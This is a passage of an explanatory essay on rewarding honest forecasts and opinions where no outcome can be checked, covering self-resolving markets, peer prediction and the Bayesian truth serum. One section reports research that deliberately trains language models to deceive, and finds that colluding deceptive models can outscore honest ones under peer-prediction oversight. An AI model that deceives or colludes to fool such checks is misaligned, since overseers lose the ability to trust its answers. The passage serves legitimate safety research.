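Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggested pairing each distant question with a second one about what other skilled forecasters would say. Participants would get feedback on the second question within days. They called this a "silver-standard" measure and advised trusting it only where it reduced noise or bias, or helped predict checkable outcomes. They also wanted to use it for judgments that have no objective answer, such as which explanations are insightful.

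The Forecasting Research Institute tried the idea in a four-month tournament in 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated risks such as human extinction by 2100 and predicted one another's estimates. The median expert gave extinction a 6% chance and the median superforecaster 1%, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

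Forecasters who were better at predicting the others' forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that among superforecasters, the best fifth at predicting others put the risk at 0.4% and the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Perhaps the best predictors understood their opponents' arguments better, and so had better grounds for their own estimates. But anyone with an unusual view who assumes that others share it will also predict them badly. In the published analysis, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were, but this doesn't mean that they were wrong about AI.

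Some short-term questions have since resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between accuracy on 38 of them and beliefs about long-term risk. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%, but AI did reach it. A participant who privately believed 30%, but knew what the superforecasters thought and was competing to match them, would have done best to report 2.3%.

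### Markets that resolve themselves

A forecaster who predicts what another team will say has to guess what that team knows. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen's *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023, revised 2025) describes a market that instead scores each forecaster against someone who has seen her forecast and learned more since.

1. A trader looks at all earlier reports, adds her own evidence and reports a probability.
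2. A lottery ends the market with a small fixed probability. Otherwise the next trader takes a turn.
3. When the market ends, the last report becomes the reference, r.
4. The last few traders receive a flat fee. The market pays everyone else for moving the forecast towards r.

A trader who moves the forecast from p to q earns

r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)],

multiplied by whatever sum the city chooses, here $1,000. If r were the actual verdict, 1 or 0, this would be an ordinary proper scoring rule. Because r is a probability, the best report is whatever the trader expects r to be.

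Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo forecast whether a panel would endorse the fish proposal. The market opens at 0.50. Each has notes from a different trial discussion, and each set of notes points to the right verdict two times in three. Ada's notes point to yes, which doubles the odds, so she reports 0.667. Ben's also point to yes, so he reports 0.80. Cleo reports last, and the market ends.

| Trader | Honest report | Payment if Cleo's notes point to no | Payment if they point to yes |
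|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.667 | $57 | $211 |
| Ben | 0.80 | −$49 | $105 |
| Cleo | 0.667 or 0.889 | Flat fee | Flat fee |

Ben thinks there is a 60% chance that Cleo's notes will point to yes. He therefore expects her report to average 0.6 × 0.889 + 0.4 × 0.667 = 0.80, which is his own belief. The same holds for any rational people who start from the same probabilities. If Ben is honest and Cleo believes him, he can't expect her extra evidence to move her up or down on average.

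A trader might still gain by misleading a later one, which is why the last few traders get a flat fee. Suppose the price is 0.80, Cleo's notes point to yes, and only one more trader will follow her. If she honestly reports 0.889, she expects about $28. If she pretends her notes point to no and reports 0.667, the next trader believes her and reports a price close to that, so she expects about $33. With more traders after her, their evidence outweighs her lie. For notes of this quality, the paper's formula guarantees honesty if at least six traders follow each trader whose pay depends on the reference.

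### The theorem and what it assumes

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that if enough traders come between each scored trader and the last trader, honest reporting is a strict perfect Bayesian equilibrium. A trader who believes the earlier reports and expects later traders to be honest always expects to earn less by misreporting. To calculate how many traders are enough, an organiser needs to know how much a trader's forecast would differ depending on which evidence she saw. An organiser who doesn't know this can use an approximate version, in which nobody expects to gain more than a small amount ε by misreporting. Each tenfold reduction in ε requires only a fixed number of extra traders.

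The proof needs several assumptions about information:

- Traders are rational, indifferent to risk and share a common prior, so they disagree only because they have seen different evidence. They also know all this about one another.
- Different evidence leads to different probabilities, so later traders can work out what an earlier one saw from her report.
- Once the true answer is fixed, one trader's evidence says nothing further about another's.
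- Every trader has some minimum amount of evidence, and nobody's evidence is close to conclusive.

The market has other equilibria. For example, everyone could repeat the opening number, but then nobody improves the forecast and the scored traders earn nothing. Repetition is therefore less attractive than in the pandemic forecasting game, where three lazy answers were enough to win the full prize. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test the market on people, and they call such tests the most important next step.

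### Buying the last word

Peter McCluskey has long objected to a simpler design that pays traders according to the market's own price at a later time. A manipulator can push that price wherever she likes, and other traders have no reliable reward for pushing back, because no outcome will ever prove them right. He considers the random ending an important improvement. If 3 of 30 traders are manipulators, the chance that one of them reports last is only 10%. But he still doubts that traders will be truthful if they are certain that no real outcome will ever settle the market.

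A manipulator doesn't have to report last. Suppose a fish wholesaler bribes Ben to report 0.50, as though his notes had pointed to no. If Cleo's notes point to yes, she reports 0.667 instead of 0.889. When only Cleo follows him, the lie costs Ben about $8 in expected payments. As more honest traders follow and their evidence outweighs his, that cost rises towards $193 and the damage to the final forecast shrinks.

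In the design from Srinivasan and colleagues' paper, nobody knows in advance who will be last, so a manipulator may have to keep paying to hold the price down. The organiser can also average several reference forecasts, or put trusted people at the end. These measures work well against one wholesaler with a small budget but are weaker against someone who enters under many names, and the paper's proof doesn't cover traders who earn money outside the market. Choosing trusted people also gives the city considerable power over the answer.

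### An experiment with urns

Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, tested the simpler design, in which the closing price settles the bets. They thought people would bet much as they do in ordinary markets, because the question is the only thing all traders can expect one another to notice. They called this the "face value" hypothesis.

Six people took part in ten rounds. In each round, the researchers randomly assigned three to a market that paid according to the true share of black balls in a virtual urn, and the other three to a market that paid according to its own closing price. Both groups received the same five random draws, a minute apart. The markets closed between one and two minutes after the last draw, at a time the participants couldn't predict.

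The self-resolving markets had an average squared error of 0.012, compared with 0.033 for the ordinary ones. Nearly all of this difference came from one round. The urn in that round contained 28% black balls, and the ordinary market closed at 72%, while the self-resolving one closed at 24%. Without that round, the averages are about 0.013 for the self-resolving markets and 0.014 for the ordinary ones.

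Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams say the experiment was too small to detect real differences between the two kinds of market. Only four participants clearly understood how the payments differed. The instructions also told traders that the closing price represented the market's judgment of the evidence, which may have encouraged them to take the question at face value. A follow-up, Ahlstrom-Vij's *Self-resolving Information Markets* (2020), also supported the hypothesis. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams did not study manipulation in the 2018 experiment and left it for later work.

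### Knowing more about the same thing

This method suits an urn because all the draws come from the same source, so a trader who has seen more of them knows more about the answer. A value question can have the same structure if it names a real panel. Suppose Ada forecasts the fish panel's vote after reading the briefing, Ben after reading a transcript of the first weekend, and Cleo after watching almost everything up to the vote. Cleo knows what Ada knew and more about the same event.

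To stretch its budget, the city could hold one weekend of deliberation on many more proposals, without a final vote, and score early forecasters against later ones who have read the transcripts. The theorem wouldn't strictly apply, because successive sessions of a panel aren't independent evidence. If one persuasive member dominates both days, for example, the second transcript mostly repeats the first. But the later forecasters would still be better informed about how that panel was likely to vote.

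The method fails when later traders differ in what they value instead of what they know. Suppose traders report how strongly they themselves favour the proposal. Of those who might come last, 60% care about fish and would report 0.9, and the rest would report 0.2, whatever the transcripts contain. The market's final number then depends on who comes last. Ada expects it to be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62 on average, so she does best to report 0.62 even if her evidence about the panel supports a different number.

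Under a common prior, people disagree only because they have different evidence, so this case cannot arise. That assumption is doubtful even for factual questions. In the existential risk tournament, participants had incentives to share their best arguments, yet after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues note that this would be puzzling if both sides had been weighing evidence as the theory requires. People have even less reason to converge when they disagree about how much a fish's pain matters.

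Asking only for forecasts of the panel's vote helps, but the reference forecaster may still answer from personal values or from a conventional idea of what ordinary residents think. Suppose a forecaster has studied panels in other cities that came to care about fish after meeting biologists, and believes the chance of endorsement is 0.8. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the other team knows about those panels and also forecasts 0.8. Otherwise, she expects them to give the conventional answer, 0.4. Her best report under reciprocal scoring is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52.

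Larger teams help less here than they did with the untranslated article. If each of 50 members has a 1% chance of finding the evidence, the team misses it about 60% of the time. A member who finds it still has to persuade enough colleagues to move the median, which may be hard if those colleagues expect the other team to stay at 0.4.

The city could reduce these problems by copying the part of the 2021 experiment that Lehmann singled out, in which the reference forecasters were scored against real outcomes. It would pay them according to the 20 randomly audited panels, and everyone else according to how close they came to the reference forecasts. The audits would keep the reference forecasters honest, and the others would get feedback within days. The others should also submit their evidence before the reference forecasters report. Then someone who has studied panels in other cities could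 influence the reference forecasts instead of having to guess whether they will reflect what she knows.

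## Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

The methods described so far pay people to forecast somebody else's verdict. The city may also want residents' own honest opinions, for example when panellists vote or when it polls residents before a panel meets. Nobody else can check those opinions, but the city can still reward honesty with peer prediction, which compares people's answers with one another.

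### Why paying for agreement hides minority views

Suppose the city asks residents whether they personally favour the fish proposal, and pays each of them $10 if another resident, chosen at random, gives the same answer. Nora favours the proposal but thinks that only a quarter of residents do. She expects to earn $2.50 on average for an honest "yes" and $7.50 for a false "no". If other supporters reason the same way, the survey will show no support for the proposal.

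Nora's opinion still tells her something about other people. Suppose everyone starts out thinking that supporters make up either 30% or 10% of the city, with equal probability. A random resident is three times as likely to be a supporter in the first case, so once Nora consults her own view, she gives that case a probability of 0.75. She therefore expects the share of supporters to be

0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.25.

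An opponent who does the same calculation expects 0.1875. Both expect supporters to be a minority, but Nora expects a larger one. Peer prediction uses that difference to reward both of them for honesty.

### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed turning each answer into a forecast of another person's answer. If Nora says yes, the city forecasts that a second resident will say yes with probability 0.25. If she says no, the city forecasts 0.1875. It then pays her according to the forecast's Brier score against the second resident's answer. Nora believes the probability is 0.25, so a false "no" worsens her expected score by (0.25 − 0.1875)², or about 0.004. An opponent who falsely says yes worsens their expected score by the same amount. Neither has to do any arithmetic if they trust the city to do it.

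In their example of product ratings, a buyer who is disappointed with a product still thinks there is a 54% chance the next buyer will be happy with it, so paying her for agreement would lead her to hide her disappointment. Under their method, with a logarithmic score where higher is better, her expected score is −0.69 if she reports honestly and −0.75 if she doesn't.

Honesty is only an equilibrium here, because Nora's calculation assumes that the second resident is honest. If everyone always says no, the city's forecast of 0.1875 is close to the outcome every time, and each resident gets a Brier score of 0.035, much better than the 0.15 to 0.19 they can expect from honesty. Nobody gains by switching to yes.

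The reward for honesty is also small. Suppose a fish wholesaler offers Nora $5 to say no. Miller and colleagues would scale up the payments until honesty was worth more than the bribe, which here means about $1,300 per point of Brier score. Nora's payment would then vary by $650 depending on one stranger's answer. The city could reduce this variation by averaging her score over many strangers, but her payment would still depend on whether supporters are 30% or 10% of the city, which she doesn't know.

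A bigger limitation is that the city has to know the probabilities that residents start from. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating them from past ratings. Witkowski and Parkes, in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, object that if people rated honestly before anyone paid them to, the payments are unnecessary, and if they didn't, their ratings are no basis for the estimate.

Miller and colleagues also say that if raters differ systematically in their tastes, the organiser must model each type of rater. On a grant panel, for example, economists and computer scientists may each prefer proposals from their own field. This is reasonable when taste only obscures a proposal's quality, but on the fish question the city is trying to find out what people care about.

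### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, Dražen Prelec of MIT published a method that doesn't require the city to know those starting probabilities. Each resident gives her own answer and predicts what share of residents will give each answer.

For each answer k, let x̄ₖ be the share of residents who give it, and let ȳₖ be the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. (The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product.) A resident who gives answer k, and predicts a share yⱼ for each possible answer j, receives the sum of two scores:

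information score = ln(x̄ₖ ÷ ȳₖ)

prediction score = Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ ÷ x̄ⱼ)

Higher is better for both scores. Suppose 30% of residents say yes to the fish proposal, but the average prediction was 20%. Everyone who said yes gets an information score of ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20) = 0.41, and everyone who said no gets ln(0.70 ÷ 0.80) = −0.13. "No" scores lower, despite having far more support, because it is less common than people predicted.

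The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. A resident who predicted 25% support gets

0.30 × ln(0.25 ÷ 0.30) + 0.70 × ln(0.75 ÷ 0.70) = −0.006,

and one who predicted 10% gets −0.15. If Nora says yes and predicts 25%, her total is therefore 0.40.

This should reward honesty because people expect the average prediction to understate how common their own answer is. Nora expects 25% of residents to say yes but knows that opponents will predict about 19%, so she expects the average prediction to be too low, which makes "yes" a good answer for her. An opponent expects about 19% to say yes and knows that supporters will predict 25%, so he expects the average prediction to be too high and "no" to be surprisingly common. The table gives their expected information scores if everyone else is honest.

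| Real opinion | Says yes | Says no |
|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| Opponent | −0.20 | 0.01 |

Nora does best by saying yes even though she thinks three-quarters of residents disagree with her.

Prelec proved that if everybody else answers and predicts honestly, each person's best response is to do the same. *“Truth serum” mechanisms for survey research* (Prelec, 2019) lists the proof's assumptions. Respondents have a common prior, which the city doesn't need to know. The sample is infinite, so no individual's answer affects the averages. People with different opinions make different predictions about everyone else, and they care only about their scores. Under these assumptions, honesty is the only strict equilibrium, apart from those where people swap labels, for example by all saying "no" to mean "yes".

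By a second theorem, a person's total score in the honest equilibrium equals the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual distribution of opinions, plus a constant that is the same for everyone. Nora gave a probability of 0.75 to supporters being 30% of the city, and her opponent gave it 0.4375. If 30% is the true share, she scores ln(0.75 ÷ 0.4375) = 0.54 more than he does, because her evidence about the city, which was her own opinion, was better than his.

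The requirement that opinions carry information can easily fail. If the city has just published an accurate poll, supporters and opponents will both predict 30%. The ratio of actual to predicted support is then 1, so every information score is zero and the scores give nobody a reason to be honest or dishonest. The method therefore works best where people are unsure what their neighbours think.

There is fairly good evidence that people treat their own opinions as informative. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, cite an experiment that asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign saying "Repent". Students who were willing gave higher estimates of how many others would be. Weaver and Prelec are less confident about the other assumptions. They doubt that people have a prior belief unaffected by their own opinion,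 and note that people who share an opinion often make quite different predictions.

### Small groups and many questions

The theorem assumes an infinite sample, but the city's panels have 25 members. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example in which three people use the truth serum and one of them expects to score −0.45 by being honest and 0.30 by lying. With the same beliefs in a very large group, she would expect 0.19 from honesty and −0.24 from lying. How large the group must be for honesty to have the higher expected score depends on the prior, which the organiser doesn't know.

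Their robust version works for any group of three or more people. To score Nora, the city picks two other residents and follows three steps.

1. It takes the first resident's prediction of how many people will say yes, and measures how far that number is from 0 or 1, whichever is nearer.
2. It moves the prediction up by that distance if Nora said yes, and down by the same distance if she said no.
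3. It pays her 1 minus the Brier score of the adjusted prediction against the second resident's answer. It pays her for her own prediction in the same way.

Suppose the first resident is an opponent, who predicts 0.1875. Nora's "yes" would move this to 0.375 and her "no" would move it to 0. If she could see the prediction, she would realise that it came from an opponent, and would put the chance of a "yes" from the second resident at 0.24. That is closer to 0.375 than to 0, and under the Brier score the forecast closer to her own probability has the better expected score, so she prefers to say yes. She also prefers to say yes if the first resident is a supporter.

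This version still needs a common prior and handles only two possible answers. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2013) extended it to more than two answers.

Witkowski and Parkes drop the common prior in the paper that criticised the use of past ratings. They ask each person for a prediction before and after she has the relevant experience. If a customer becomes more pessimistic about other buyers' cameras after trying her own, the organiser infers that she had a bad experience. The organiser scores both of her predictions against another customer's inferred experience, so customers can start with different beliefs. Witkowski and Parkes point out that the method can't be used in an opinion poll, because respondents already hold their opinions when they arrive.

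The city could use this method with a deliberative panel, since it can collect predictions before and after deliberation, but panellists also hear one another speak. Someone who hears three neighbours defend the fish will predict more support than she did before, even if they failed to persuade her, and the method would record her as a supporter.

Another family of methods asks for no predictions and relies on people answering many questions. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, score two people by how often they agree on the same question minus how often their answers to different questions match. Suppose two honest residents agree on 80% of the proposals they both judge, and each says yes half the time. Their answers to different proposals match 50% of the time, so they score 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. Two residents who say yes to everything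 score 1 − 1 = 0. Shnayder and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, extended the approach to more than two answers by working out which pairs of answers tend to occur together.

These methods remove the reward for lazy agreement, and the organiser doesn't need to know the prior. But they assume the questions look alike to people before they answer. Suppose residents say yes to 70% of the city's other proposals, and Nora still thinks only 25% favour the fish one. She expects a "yes" on fish to earn 0.25 − 0.70 = −0.45, and a "no" to earn 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45, so she again has a strong incentive to lie. The city would have to group its proposals so that residents expect similar support for everything in a group, which is difficult when the subjects range from school meals to cemetery rules.

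### The surprisingly popular answer

We can also use the same two questions to choose an answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed choosing whichever answer is more common than people predicted. Prelec illustrates this with state capitals.

| Claim | Said yes | Predicted to say yes | Surprisingly popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|
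| Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania | 67% | 77% | No |
| Columbia is the capital of South Carolina | 64% | 59% | Yes |

Both of these answers are correct, although a majority vote gets the Philadelphia question wrong. Weighting the votes by confidence wouldn't help, since both sides were equally confident. But people who knew that the capital is Harrisburg also knew that most people would say Philadelphia, while those who said Philadelphia didn't know this was a common mistake. As a result, more people answered "no" than the group predicted.

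Ranking several options is harder, because four options can be ranked in 24 ways and few people could predict the share of voters who would choose each one. In *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, Hosseini and colleagues (2021) ask for much less, such as each voter's own ranking and a guess at other people's favourite.

MIT's *Bayesian truth serum* page lists projects that apply these methods to art, chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasts. *Surprising Popularity*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, notes that the method doesn't require the people running it to learn the truth later, so they could apply it to the morality of abortion.

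If 30% favour the fish proposal and people predicted 20%, the surprisingly popular answer is yes. But the rule works in the Philadelphia case because one group knows something the other doesn't and can foresee the other group's mistake. Higher support for the fish proposal than predicted might only mean that supporters had kept quiet about it, or that opponents don't talk to many vegetarians. The rule would give the same answer in either case. Experiments on moral questions have exposed further problems.

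### Does the truth serum make people more honest?

To test honesty, researchers need questions on which they can detect a false answer. Weaver and Prelec showed people lists of brands, historical figures, scientific terms and so on, in which a third of the items were made up, and asked which items they recognised.

In the first experiment, 133 people judged 72 items. In the truth serum group, each person who scored in the top third received $25, while in the other group a randomly chosen third received $25 each. Some people in each group also received 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise. The second experiment had 117 participants, paid people according to their score on each item, and raised the bonus for claiming recognition to 25 cents. The table gives the percentage of items people said they recognised.

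| Items | No extra incentive | Bonus for claiming | Truth serum | Truth serum and bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, real | 58 | 71 | 57 | 57 |
| First experiment, invented | 20 | 42 | 14 | 14 |
| Second experiment, real | 58 | 77 | 54 | 56 |
| Second experiment, invented | 24 | 55 | 13 | 16 |

The truth serum reduced false claims and almost cancelled the effect of the bonus. Some of the remaining false claims were probably honest mistakes. For example, 54% of people in one truth serum group thought they recognised "interjunction", presumably because they confused it with "interjection".

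Weaver and Prelec calculated the truth-serum scores that people in the bonus-only group would have received. Claiming to recognise an invented item would have scored 0.23 on average, because so many people had exaggerated that false claims were surprisingly common. When the truth serum was in place from the start, the same claim lost about 1 point. The formula therefore rewards honesty only when most other people are already honest, as the theory implies.

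The instructions alone could also have produced the effect. Participants read that an MIT professor had invented the scoring, that *Science* had published it, and that it rewarded the truth. In a third experiment, Weaver and Prelec removed this explanation and showed 27 people what each answer earned, using scores from the previous experiment. Participants claimed to recognise invented items less often as they progressed through the list, and by the last quarter they did so no more often than the earlier truth serum group. This is decent evidence that payments alone can teach people to be honest, although the payments were based on scores from a group whose answers were already mostly honest.

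A fourth experiment compared the truth serum with a signed oath when all participants were paid to claim recognition. Those who signed the oath claimed to recognise 52% of invented items, while those in the truth serum group claimed to recognise 21%.

The fifth is the closest to the city's problem. Participants voted on whether everyone in the study should give $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts, an American agency that funds arts projects. 44% were in favour when the vote was binding, compared with 76% when it was hypothetical. With the truth serum, the hypothetical figure fell to 47%, or 50% among people who had practised with the scoring first. Another team had found that the truth serum only partly removed this kind of bias, and Weaver and Prelec weren't sure why their result was better. The groups were also small, with 114 people in total.

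John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) tested the truth serum in a survey of more than 2,000 academic psychologists about questionable research practices, where nobody could check the answers. They offered to donate to charity on the respondents' behalf, and told one group that truthful answers would increase the donation. They told this group that there was no need to understand the formula, but linked to Prelec's paper, an approach Prelec's slides call the "intimidation" method. In the truth serum group 1.7% admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6% in the control group. It seems safe to read this as greater honesty, because few people would invent such a confession. The city couldn't make the same inference if the truth serum raised support for the fish proposal, since residents might be hiding either opinion.

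Results on philosophical opinions are weaker. Philipp Schoenegger proposed the truth serum for experimental philosophy, which surveys people about philosophical cases and usually pays them the same whatever they answer. In his first test, the truth serum changed people's answers on rating scales. In *Taking a Closer Look at the Bayesian Truth Serum* (2022), Schoenegger and Steven Verheyen tried to replicate this and tested separately whether higher expected pay or the prediction task could explain the effect. They found no significant difference between people under the truth serum and people paid a flat amount.

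They did find weak evidence that predicting other people's answers changes people's own answers. If it does, asking Nora how many of her neighbours care about fish might change the opinion the city wanted her to report. The city could check by asking only half the residents for predictions and comparing the two halves' opinions.

### Language models that predict one another

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. The aim is to assess models that are too capable for their evaluators to check. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, the expert, estimates how likely each participant was to give its answer, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer the expert reads is the source, and the participant whose answer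 it predicts is the target. The source earns

ln Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − ln Pr(target's answer).

If the source's answer raises the expert's probability from 0.20 to 0.30, the source scores ln 1.5, or 0.41. The participants take turns in each role, and the method adds up each participant's scores over all targets and experts. The expert can be much weaker than the participants. The idea is that somebody who gets a tricky problem right can often help others predict people's mistakes, while somebody who gets it wrong is less help in predicting the right answer.

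Their first theorem, which builds on earlier work, shows that if all participants and experts share a prior, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher expected payment. Everyone can't earn more by always saying no, because when the answers are certain to be the same, the expert can predict them without reading any, and the sources earn nothing.

The second theorem allows priors to differ, as long as everyone's prior comes at random from the same population. Let I limit how far one answer can change the log-probability of another, and let L limit how far two priors can differ in the log-probability they give an answer. With probability 1 − δ, nobody can expect to gain more than ε by deviating from honesty if the numbers of participants and experts are both at least

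16(I + L)/ε × ln[(I + L)/ε + |A|/δ],

where |A| is the number of possible answers. For a yes-or-no question with I and L both equal to 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that comes to about 1,300 participants and 1,300 experts. The theorem also needs a slightly different way of combining the experts' predictions. It gives a sufficient number and the method may well work with fewer, but the guarantee doesn't cover the small groups in the experiments.

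Qiu and colleagues tested the method with models ranging from 135 million to 405 billion parameters, on 37,079 questions from 85 subjects. In the training experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. Then, using a 135-million-parameter expert, they trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores over those with low ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy. Asking a model to judge the answers directly worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

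Small experts often did better than large ones at detecting deception. Judges that rated answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. A weak juror relies on the witness more than a capable one who can work out the answer alone, so a lie does more damage to the weak juror's predictions and lowers the witness's score more.

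The pattern isn't entirely regular. An expert with 360 million parameters scored the honest copy of a 3-billion-parameter model above its deceptive copy on 80% of questions. A 3-billion-parameter expert did so for a 7-billion-parameter model on only 44%, which is worse than chance. In another test, the correlation between a participant's score and whether its answer was correct was 0.19 with a half-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Anyone using the method therefore needs some questions with known answers to choose an expert.

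Deceptive models can also outscore honest ones when enough of the participants are deceptive. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive model scored below the others, but two or three deceptive models scored above the honest ones. This was less of a problem with a much smaller expert. The theorems don't rule it out, because they cover only one participant deviating at a time.

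Qiu and colleagues removed the correct answers before calculating scores, then used them to check accuracy. They could do this because nearly all the questions came from tests in subjects such as mathematics, science and law. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. They suspect that models' priors differ less in scientific subjects.

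Nobody can run that check on the fish proposal, and models can predict one another well for reasons unrelated to the truth. The panels that Jang and colleagues simulated with six different models all reached the opposite verdict from the real panel, so each model's verdict would have correctly predicted the other five.

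## Conformity on moral questions

The objection to peer prediction is that, on moral questions, it can reward people for reporting a slogan or a shared first reaction instead of a judgment they have thought through. Suppose a survey that uses peer prediction asks a resident about farmed fish. She could spend an evening with the evidence and work out what she thinks, or she could repeat "people before animals", a phrase everybody in the city knows. Her neighbours' answers are more likely to match the phrase, so the survey can reward her more for repeating it.

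This is narrower than the complaint that peer prediction rewards majorities. Under the truth serum, Nora did best by supporting the fish proposal even though she expected most residents to oppose it. But in that argument she had only one opinion to report. If she has both a first reaction and a considered view, the organiser can't tell which one she reported.

### A free signal and a costly one

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) proved in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that no method can rule this out if it uses only people's reports and has no prior knowledge of how their information is distributed. Their main example is students who mark one another's essays. A student can read an essay carefully or glance at its length, formatting and grammar, and other students who glance will see the same things.

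Payments based only on people's answers can't guarantee that the thoughtful equilibrium leaves every participant at least as well off as any other. A designer would like that guarantee because then nobody would want the whole group to switch to something lazier. Suppose the low-effort signal follows the same statistical pattern as the high-effort one, so that two people who glance agree exactly as often as two people who read. The organiser sees only their answers and pays both groups the same. The people who glanced are all better off because they saved themselves the effort.

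Signals that take little effort to read often do better than that, because people agree about them more. Dasgupta and Ghosh's method, for example, takes how often two people agree on the same proposal and subtracts how often their answers to different proposals match. Suppose the city pays $10 per point for a batch of proposals about animals. The slogan implies "yes" to half of them and "no" to the rest, and recognising this takes no effort. Reflecting on a proposal takes effort worth $1. Two residents who reflect agree 80% of the time, and a reflective answer matches the slogan 60% of the time. The table shows what a resident expects to earn per proposal, minus the value of her effort.

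| | Others reflect | Others repeat the slogan |
|---|---|---|
| She reflects | $2 | $0 |
| She repeats the slogan | $1 | $5 |

Reflection is an equilibrium, since someone who alone switches to the slogan loses $1. But repeating the slogan is also an equilibrium, and it pays everyone two and a half times as much. The subtraction, which was meant to stop people from saying yes to everything, doesn't help here because the slogan gives different answers to different proposals and so looks like information.

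The theorem doesn't cover Prelec's original truth serum, whose guarantee needs an infinite sample, but the serum has a related weakness. When its two scores have equal weight, they add up to zero across all respondents, whatever anyone says, so they can't compensate residents as a group for the effort of reflecting.

Repeating the slogan pays only if others repeat it too. In a later summary of the work, *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020) concede that a large class might not settle on one superficial feature, though students who combine several could still arrive at similar marks. Repeating a slogan pays much less in a divided city. If 60% of residents repeat one slogan and 40% repeat its opposite, two random residents agree 52% of the time and expect only 20 cents per proposal. The objection is therefore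 strongest when a church or a political party surveys its own members.

Allowing only yes-or-no answers adds to the pressure to conform. Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, studied people whose opinions come in degrees but who can only answer yes or no. Several well-known methods lose most of the equilibria they have when opinions are also just yes or no. This could happen with a simple payment for agreement. Suppose everyone who leans towards yes is meant to say yes. A resident who leans only slightly towards yes expects 40% of others to say yes, so she earns more by saying no. Once people like her say no, residents who lean slightly more towards yes expect fewer yeses than before, and they switch too. Monroe also designed a method with more stable equilibria, which gives the organiser some choice over how strong an opinion must be to count as a yes.

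### Checking answers against a trusted panel

Gao and colleagues' second result is more useful to the city. The organiser audits a random share of the questions, pays people for agreeing with a trusted report on those questions, and pays a flat fee for the rest. Nobody's pay depends on what other participants report, so they gain nothing by coordinating. If audits are frequent enough, thinking carefully and reporting honestly is a dominant strategy.

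Gao and colleagues compared this with hybrid methods that use peer prediction on the unaudited questions instead of a flat fee. They proved that, for a long list of existing methods, the hybrids need at least as many audits, even though they use more information and aim only for a truthful equilibrium that pays best.

Suppose the city pays $250 for matching a panel on an audited proposal. Reflective answers match the panel 80% of the time and the slogan matches it 60% of the time, so reflection is worth an extra $50 if there is an audit. With a flat fee on the other proposals, reflection pays for itself once the audit rate a satisfies

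50a ≥ 1,

which is 2%, or 20 panels for 1,000 proposals. If the city instead uses the $10 peer prediction payments on the other proposals, a group that repeats the slogan earns $2 more per person on each of them than a group that reflects. The thoughtful equilibrium then pays best only if

50a ≥ 1 + 2(1 − a),

which takes an audit rate of about 5.8%, or 58 panels. The peer payments partly cancel the effect of the audits.

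Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, object that this comparison holds the payments fixed, although the minimum audit rate depends heavily on them. If the city paid only $10 for matching a panel, it would need to audit half the proposals. They also point out that the theorem applies only when the lazy equilibrium pays better even if effort is no burden and there are no audits, which nearly assumes that peer prediction has failed. In their simulations, several methods motivated effort about as well as checking half the answers.

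In those simulations, however, people who made no effort guessed at random, so they had no slogan in common. Xu and colleagues accept that low-effort signals could still be a very strong objection in practice. Their example is people rating a chatbot's answers, who find it easier to judge whether an answer sounds authoritative than whether it is true.

On a value question, how well the audit works also depends on the panel. If the 25 panellists themselves fall back on "people before animals", the slogan will match their verdict every time, and no audit rate will reward reflection. Even with a thoughtful panel, the audits would pay Nora to forecast its verdict, whereas the city wanted peer prediction to elicit her own opinion.

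### Paying for what the slogan leaves out

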